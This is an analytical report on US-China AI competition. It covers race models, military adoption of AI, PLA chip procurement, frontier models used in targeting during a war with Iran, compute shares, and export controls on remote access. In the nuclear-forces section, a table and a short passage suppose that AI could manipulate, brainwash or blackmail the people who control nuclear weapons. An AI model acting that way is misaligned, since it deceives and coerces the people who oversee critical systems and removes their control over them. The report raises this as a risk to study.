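Formal models of AI races show that having many competitors can also lead teams to cut corners and cause accidents, though these models don't cover war. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

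Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If all teams know each other's skill, the second-best team would drop all precautions to win, so the best team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no greater than its lead in skill. That lead averages one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n. These assumptions give the following chances of disaster.

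| Teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in both columns, and so does giving them more information. The figures are high because the teams strongly dislike losing. If each team instead valued a rival's safe victory halfway between its own victory and a disaster, two uninformed teams would take every precaution, but five would still run a 60 percent risk of disaster.

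In this model, learning exactly how close a rival is can make a team take more risks. That is a problem for proposals to have governments monitor each other's AI. Kreps, for instance, hopes that monitoring would prevent wars that start with a misunderstanding. Inspectors might prevent some of this extra risk-taking by checking each side's precautions as well as its progress, so that a government could see that its rival was not neglecting safety.

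*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states in more detail. Each state's knowledge grows randomly over time, so the state that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait to understand the technology better, deploy a safer version, or deploy a more powerful version that is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

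In this model, a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. A state that is far behind, or doesn't greatly fear losing, will not risk cutting corners, and the danger increases if it catches up. A state that is only a little behind and sees its opponent's victory as a catastrophe will take that risk, and the danger falls once it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this second state to a runner who is close enough to win, but only by cheating. Hatz summarises the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, which leaves out the case where catching up makes both sides safer.

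For intense rivals such as the United States and China, this suggests that narrowing a large gap in compute could first raise the risk of an accident and then, if China drew level, reduce it. Friendly holders of compute matter much less. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon faster, whereas Russia might. A new data centre in Europe or Japan would therefore add much less pressure to neglect safety than one in a hostile country.

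In the model, better safety research can also increase the total risk, because a state that would have avoided a risky version of the technology may use it once it becomes somewhat safer. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk. That level is lower when the two states are more hostile, because they are already taking more risks.

Stafford and colleagues mention a false warning of attack as one way an accident could start a war, but neither model lets a state decide to attack. The later models by Abraham and colleagues and by Root also have only two players, so they cannot show how a third state might join a coalition or play the other two against each other.

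### How smaller wars spread military AI

Countries with little compute of their own can still affect the risk of war between the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that researchers on AI and war have paid too little attention to civil wars, proxy wars and all other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly.

Smaller wars spread military AI because armies improve their weapons faster in combat than on a test range, and their allies learn from the results. In Ukraine, Russia's Lancet drones use small Nvidia computers to recognise targets near the end of their flight. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russia's drones, and Iran has used lessons from Ukraine to improve weapons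 it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

Fighters also carry their skills elsewhere. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and some cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. But the attacks began to increase before those reports, and Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread this way so far.

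In one account, the escalation of a smaller war into a great-power war requires three steps: the great powers join on opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and diplomacy fails. In an invented example, there are 20 smaller wars in a decade, 30 percent draw in rival great powers, 10 percent of those bring serious pressure to escalate, and diplomacy contains 95 percent of such crises. The expected number of great-power wars is then 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.03. If diplomacy contained only 90 percent of the crises, the expected number would double to 0.06.

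The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of direct war to good crisis management under constant danger. Leaders usually had hours to decide and channels for talking to each other. AI could shorten the time for decisions and produce convincing fakes during a crisis, though it could also improve early warning. Because AI could raise the risk in some ways and lower it in others, Kempkey and colleagues think the added risk from proxy wars may be small.

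They are also cautious about the arms race that battlefield testing might encourage. They are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but call the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles in Ukraine, and weapons that favour defence can discourage war. Much of the new spending on autonomous weapons may be ordinary modernisation, and arms races do not always end in war.

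One case counts against Deutsch and Singer's view of divided attention. In 2023 Azerbaijan launched a military operation while the war in Ukraine was distracting Russia, Armenia's protector. Armenia then began to look to the West for security. A great power with several quarrels may have less energy for each, but its smaller allies may also become easier to attack.

More holders of compute could mean more potential protectors for such countries. Kempkey and colleagues expect cheap autonomous weapons to reduce the troops and equipment a new protector needs to replace an old one, so countries would change allegiance faster and more often. Each change leaves rivals unsure whether the new protector will fight, and tempts them to find out. This could happen even if the United States and China kept nearly all the large data centres, because smaller states can use openly available models and put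 inexpensive chips in their drones.

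## The case that hardware share changes little, and how chips become military strength

A country's share of the best AI hardware may matter less than the other views assume if drones with inexpensive chips can change who wins a smaller war. Sceptics argue that nuclear weapons let even a weak state deter an invasion, however many chips the invader owns. They also argue that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so a few months' lead in AI models may make no difference in battle. If the sceptics are right, the United States could lose its lead in compute without war becoming much more or less likely.

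### Nuclear weapons and very advanced AI

James Fearon, the political scientist who described the commitment problem, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even superintelligence would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He uses the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that could hardly have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. North Korea's warheads now make it fairly safe from invasion, even though the United States has thousands more.

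A state with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a richer and better-armed opponent. A lead in compute could make the United States richer and better armed, but it would not make Taiwan matter more to Washington than to Beijing.

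To escape this, a country with advanced AI would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that AI could do either.

A first strike would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse at full scale. If an attacker had to destroy 100 weapons and had an independent 99 percent chance against each, it would destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. With a 99.9 percent chance against each, it would succeed 90 percent of the time, but the attacker could not know which figure was right without a full test.

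The defender could also make the attacker's task harder. It could build decoys, keep more bombers in the air, or move missile submarines into large lakes that an enemy's navy cannot enter. To get past missile defences, it could use missiles that change course at random, so that no computer could predict their path, or smuggle small warheads into the attacker's country. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon points out that many of these countermeasures need no advanced AI.

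Fearon says only that an attacker could not be confident of success. Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon draws on, and argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the readings of enough sensors to find every weapon.

He makes a good case that a nuclear power can protect its forces, but a weaker one that it will do so in time. He accepts that AI could weaken a country's present defences and start an arms race as that country tried to restore them. Even then, he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each government fears the other is about to strike.

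Fearon's argument also does not cover the whole military balance. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Pacific early in an attack on the island. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers must expose themselves to cross open ground. So a change in compute could still affect a war over Taiwan, even if it could not threaten the survival of China or the United States.

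### Which dangers engineers can measure

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are looking for ways to find American submarines. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many were for technology to detect American vessels on and under the sea. The requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether the technology works.

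Better sensors could make submarines much easier to find. Suppose a submarine escapes its pursuers at 10 kilometres an hour. After a day it could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of where they lost it. That area is 576 times what one sensor covers if it can hear the submarine from 10 kilometres away, but only about six times if it can hear it from 100 kilometres. Ten times the range therefore gives a sensor a hundred times the coverage. The submarine can make the search harder again by staying out of contact for longer, since doubling the time quadruples the area to search.

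Nobody can yet test how quickly AI will improve a sensor, though navies can test its range at sea. Pruet and colleagues assume a tenfold speed-up to show what might be at stake. Assessing the other threats to nuclear forces also involves both guesses and questions that engineers can answer.

| Threat | What engineers can test | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | How far away a sensor can detect a quiet submarine | How much AI will speed up research, and how quickly navies will respond |
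| Finding mobile launchers | Whether software can tell a launcher from a decoy | How an enemy would hide its launchers in a real crisis |
| Missile defence | Whether an interceptor can hit a manoeuvring missile | Whether a whole defence would work against a large attack |
| Attacks on command systems | Whether known methods can break into a network | Whether an unknown method exists, and whether AI could manipulate the operators |

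Command systems could be the weakest point in Fearon's argument. An attacker who could block launch orders might disable many weapons with one intrusion, rather than needing 100 separate successes. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. He recommends disconnecting command systems from other networks more thoroughly and protecting radio orders with paper tables of random codes. He would be surprised if engineers could not secure those links, though this is only his judgement.

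Fearon has no answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, one of the dangers Amodei describes. He remarks that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems in such a world.

More compute would help mainly with research and with interpreting sensor data. A country would still have to build and deploy the sensors and interceptors, and its rivals might see some of that work. A lead in chips alone is therefore unlikely to cause a sudden loss of nuclear deterrence. Attacks on command systems are the main exception, because they need little new equipment.

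### How long armies take to adopt a technology

General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, change many industries at once. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain lasting power more by spreading these technologies through the whole economy than by inventing them first or dominating one new industry. This spread takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers. Japan led the world in memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

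Ding and Allan Dafoe apply this idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using the history of electricity. Electricity eventually affected nearly everything armies did, but the effects came late and often indirectly, through more productive industry. They also argue that such technologies favour armed forces backed by strong industry. If AI follows this pattern, a lead in hardware could be worth little in battle for some years but a good deal later.

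In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make them the centre of a fleet. An AI model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, so on Horowitz's theory a lack of money should not hold back most armies for long, though the need to reorganise could delay them much longer.

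Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it. He compared an unprepared force to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, military AI needs clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who may act on its results. It adds that most military AI also needs a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so troops cannot build them into weapons.

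The Cipher Brief concludes that an American lead of three to six months over openly available Chinese models is effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage. But slow adoption erases the lead only if the follower adopts faster. If both countries take three years to put a model into service, a leader that starts six months ahead will still be six months ahead when the models reach the troops. If the leader takes three years and the follower takes two, the leader will end up six months behind.

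Adoption speed could therefore matter more than a small gap between models, but the evidence on who adopts faster is mixed. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese leaders hope to win by adopting AI faster. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. That suggests the PLA is experimenting quickly, but the requests included no major weapons systems, and a successful prototype may still take years to reach ordinary units.

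### Training, running and carrying a model

Armed forces depend on compute in several ways, and a national lead does not help equally with all of them.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires a large number of advanced chips working together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country's total matters less than how many chips one company can bring together. It estimated that China had about a third as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, but enough to match the largest American training runs, which used roughly 100,000. Companies need more chips as training runs grow. An American lead therefore limits Chinese training only while it prevents every Chinese company from assembling a large enough cluster. Once a model is trained, anyone who obtains it can use it without repeating the training.

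The total number of chips matters more for running many copies of a large model. A country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies, but the military value of the extra copies depends on the task. If an army has 1,000 drone cameras and one chip can analyse the video from ten of them, it needs 100 chips, and more would not help with that task. Searching for unknown software flaws or testing designs for a new material has no such obvious limit, so a large national lead in compute could remain useful for those tasks.

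A drone can run a small model on a modest chip that uses little power. Because the model runs on board, the drone can keep working when an enemy jams its connection, and the size of a country's data centres hardly matters. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that combining data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions all require advanced chips, while some systems that recognise objects in images do not. He does not expect stricter export controls to stop all Chinese military AI.

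Even the largest stocks of compute have not yet brought decisive military strength. In a February 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than 5 million AI chips, which in one day could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. Although OpenAI sells AI, they concede that either AI is not yet capable enough for output on that scale to change the foundations of national power, or people have not found the right way to use it.

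### What the PLA tries to buy

PLA purchasing documents suggest that parts of the Chinese military want American chips, although Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the PLA could not rely on them and did not need them. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

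In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. It wanted them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The larger model had 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips could hold one copy of the model and all 16 could hold eight. Other requests were for a server with Nvidia H20s and for time on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide V100s or A100s.

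A request does not prove that chips were delivered, but there is also evidence of purchases. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian researches military aircraft and missiles, and has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. It bought two Nvidia H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Its management school received the chips. Its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months, at about $62,000 a server, to adapt and train AI models. The records contain little information about where the chips came from.

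Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, traced 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records. He found that the controls caused shortages and delays but did not stop the PLA from getting chips. Some sellers hid American chips inside servers they described as Chinese. Costello works for WireScreen, which sells information about Chinese firms and so has an interest in such findings. His findings do agree with CSET's.

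Nobody outside the PLA knows how much it depends on these chips. McFaul and Bresnick say the documents they studied cannot show the scale of use, and many of the requests in those documents require Chinese technology. A Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025) found that PLA-linked organisations also seek and use Huawei chips. But those chips still trail Nvidia's, according to a November 2026 report by a congressional commission, described in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

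These orders are tiny compared with the millions of chips in American data centres. An American lead of any size does little to stop a buyer who needs 16 chips, and export controls would have to be almost perfect to stop one. The controls probably affect the PLA more through China's AI companies. The PLA has asked for DeepSeek models for translation, flight-path analysis, propaganda, cyberattack training and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so controls that slow DeepSeek also slow the PLA. If the United States lost its lead, the PLA would gain better models and more copies of them, but it already has enough hardware to experiment.

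### American forces and the war with Iran

The United States has used frontier models in its war with Iran. Its main system for organising intelligence is Maven, from the software company Palantir. Analysts use it to review satellite images and drone video, and language models including Anthropic's Claude helped them identify possible targets, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays BBC reporting. VOV's *Chiến sự Iran hé lộ vai trò mới của AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, with coordinates. Planning that used to take days or weeks became almost immediate.

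The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, made a stronger claim about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He said in a sworn statement that Grok enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Fields 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*), or about one target every three minutes. But Stanley had reason to stress Grok's importance, because he was supporting the government's effort to protect an xAI data centre from a pollution lawsuit. He also did not say how many targets the same forces could have struck without it.

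These reports show that frontier models have moved beyond experiments, at least in planning, but not that the models decided any battle. The United States was far stronger than Iran before it used AI, and each of those targets still needed a munition. Once a force can find targets faster than it can strike them, more compute will not help until it has more weapons.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it is for an armed force to replace models it depends on. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon missed the deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was still preparing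 to move its classified work. Lauren Kahn of CSET told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are not "plug and play".

This supports the sceptics' claim that armed forces change slowly, but it also shows how useful the Pentagon found Claude. La Nación's *Es oficial* reports that Pentagon staff used Anthropic's products throughout the dispute, including its new Mythos models. Some military users were therefore working with a new line of models within months of its release, whereas armed forces usually take years to adopt new technology. Once a system like Maven has the necessary data and security approvals, adding a better model may take far less time than building the system did.

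### Cyberattacks and automated research

Cyber operations could turn compute into strength faster than most earlier technologies did. An armed force can use a better method of breaking into a network without building a new ship or retraining a division. Specialist units already do this work with software, so the reorganisation that Horowitz considers important should be smaller. Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Mythos Preview, is the clearest sign in 2026 that models could take over much of the skilled labour.

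Running more copies of a model could matter a great deal in the search for software flaws. Suppose one attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. A hundred independent attempts would find it about 10 percent of the time, and a thousand about 63 percent of the time. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance, a hundred would almost always find it, and a tenfold advantage in compute would add almost nothing. A lead in compute is therefore most useful for finding hard-to-find flaws that a rival has missed. Defenders can also use a lead to find and repair flaws in their own software first.

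A country can also attack with a model that runs on someone else's chips. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that a group linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces, a case Anthropic disclosed. But a company can close such an account when it notices the misuse, so a state that wanted to attack on a large scale in wartime would still need its own compute or a trusted supplier.

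Automated research could have wider effects, because it could improve sensors, materials and weapons as well as software. The public evidence for a military effect is much weaker than for cyber operations. The PLA laboratory's request for 16 H100s shows that military researchers want to use language models, but not that the models have produced a better weapon. More compute could help them test many designs in simulation, but they would still need to build prototypes and try them in the field.

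Fearon expects the most important military effects of AI to depend on which country uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient. If so, an American lead in chips could be worth less. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that openly available models let Chinese factories use AI with less compute and gather valuable data in the process. Even successful limits on training compute might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. If AI produced new weapon designs faster than either country could manufacture them, factories would matter more than extra chips.

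## How large the lead is and whether it is being lost

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and China's chip factories are not closing the gap. The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller, partly because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, smuggle them in and train on the answers of American models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop most of the renting.

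### Shares of the world's compute

About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These estimates, from October 2026, rely on customs records and include the chips that China makes itself. They show where chips are, not who owns or uses them.

Other measures give China a somewhat larger share. Epoch AI put it at 15 percent in May 2025, using a dataset of known computing clusters that covers only about 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, according to *US vs China*, an online dashboard. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat such figures for China as a minimum, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

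Counting by owner gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by the electrical power the chips need. This measure inflates China's share because Chinese chips need more power for the same work, but it also omits smuggled chips.

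| What the measure counts | United States | China | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and perhaps some smuggled ones |
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Most of the world's clusters |
| Chips by owner | At least 71% | About 11%, by power | Smuggled and rented chips |

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty about how many AI chips are in China. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the estimate of 1.3 million for compute that wasn't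 smuggled is right, the total could be as low as 1.6 million or as high as 2.9 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be between 9 and 17 percent.

Trade records offer some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove smuggling.

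Chinese companies can also remotely use chips that never enter China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips because renting them was generally legal at the time. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard.

If a quarter of China's compute is abroad, China can use a third more than it has at home. Its share of the world's compute would then be about 13 percent instead of 10, and the American lead would be a little over fivefold instead of sevenfold. These figures combine estimates from two organisations that may count compute differently, so they are only a rough guide.

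### Chinese chips against Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

Other Chinese companies design AI chips, but so do other American companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped Google chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's likely output for the whole year.

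Huawei depends increasingly on SMIC to make its processors. Export controls stop SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

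For now, memory limits Huawei's output even more. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

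With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

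These forecasts rely on outside estimates of how fast Chinese memory makers will expand, and those estimates could be badly wrong. But even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much compute through 2028 as Huawei could with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

H100-equivalents compare only chips' peak calculation speed, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against relying on that alone. A chip generating text often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move that data, also matters. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for Huawei's best chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's, compared with 1 percent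 when measured by calculation speed.

Even a single chip's rating depends on the number format used to measure it. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950 at about half an H100, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of it between the H100 and the faster H200. The number format may explain part of the difference. The Ascend does half as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100, and matches the H100's 8-bit speed only when it uses 4-bit numbers. AI models can often run on less precise numbers, and the H100 was not built to speed up 4-bit work.

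Huawei's chips probably perform worse than their ratings, because the software for programming them is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei links hundreds of its weaker chips into one system, but the 384-chip version draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems.

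Huawei has built an AI data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with computing capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases this estimate on evidence including satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. The site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, measured by rated speed, in the year to April 2026. This is weak evidence that China is catching up with the United States, because it happened when Nvidia's official exports to China paused. Huawei can gain market share in China even while China falls further behind.

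### The gap between models

Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones. The Cipher Brief put the American lead over openly available Chinese models at three to six months. *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the gap shrank from somewhere between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 points in March 2026.

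The Stanford figure draws on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If both models answer easy questions well, they will get similar numbers of votes, even if one is much better at hard research or finding software flaws. Arena also can't rank models that companies keep to themselves. The gap in militarily useful abilities could therefore be wider than the votes suggest.

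Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps explain how Chinese companies keep up with fewer chips. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to translate them. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from Alibaba. OpenAI had already paid for the computation to train o1, so the researchers could use o1's abilities without repeating that computation.

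Reuters found this example by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Business Times. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor among several, including better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle this. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

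Distillation can't copy all of a stronger model's abilities, and it still requires computing power. It also leaves the follower dependent on the leader, as the Shanghai researchers themselves warned. A company that relies on it heavily would struggle to build models better than the ones it learns from.

### From the first controls to H200 sales

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the restrictions to Nvidia's modified A800 and H800. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

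In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but later decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China.

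H200 sales to China could matter more than years of progress in Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek researchers rated Huawei's best chip at the time as having 60 percent of an H100's performance. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has faster memory. A million H200s would provide more compute than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. By November 2026, however, Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese market, according to Business Standard.

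### The rule on overseas data centres

Until late 2026, American export controls mainly restricted where chips could be shipped. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore and train its models over the internet. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued a rule to prevent this, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments.

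A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A subsidiary registered in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is how many trillion calculations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. The largest American training runs in 2025 used more than a hundred times as many chips.

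Data centres that share work over a network count as one data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent more than the limit to a Chinese company, it must first get a licence.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge in export law includes being aware that something is very likely. Suppliers therefore cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions, and must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. If a company from a third country rents chips to train a model for a Chinese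 firm, the rental also counts towards the limit. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because the government thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for less trusted designers and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

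Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, BIS said in guidance released on 1 December that some of these operators must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it would consider each request separately. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, points out that applying by that date is not enough. The rule is not a complete ban, so its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

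AnJie Broad also finds it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If it applies to each customer, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same data centre. One company might also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It could run models for many users on those chips, but they would be poorly suited to training a large model together, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

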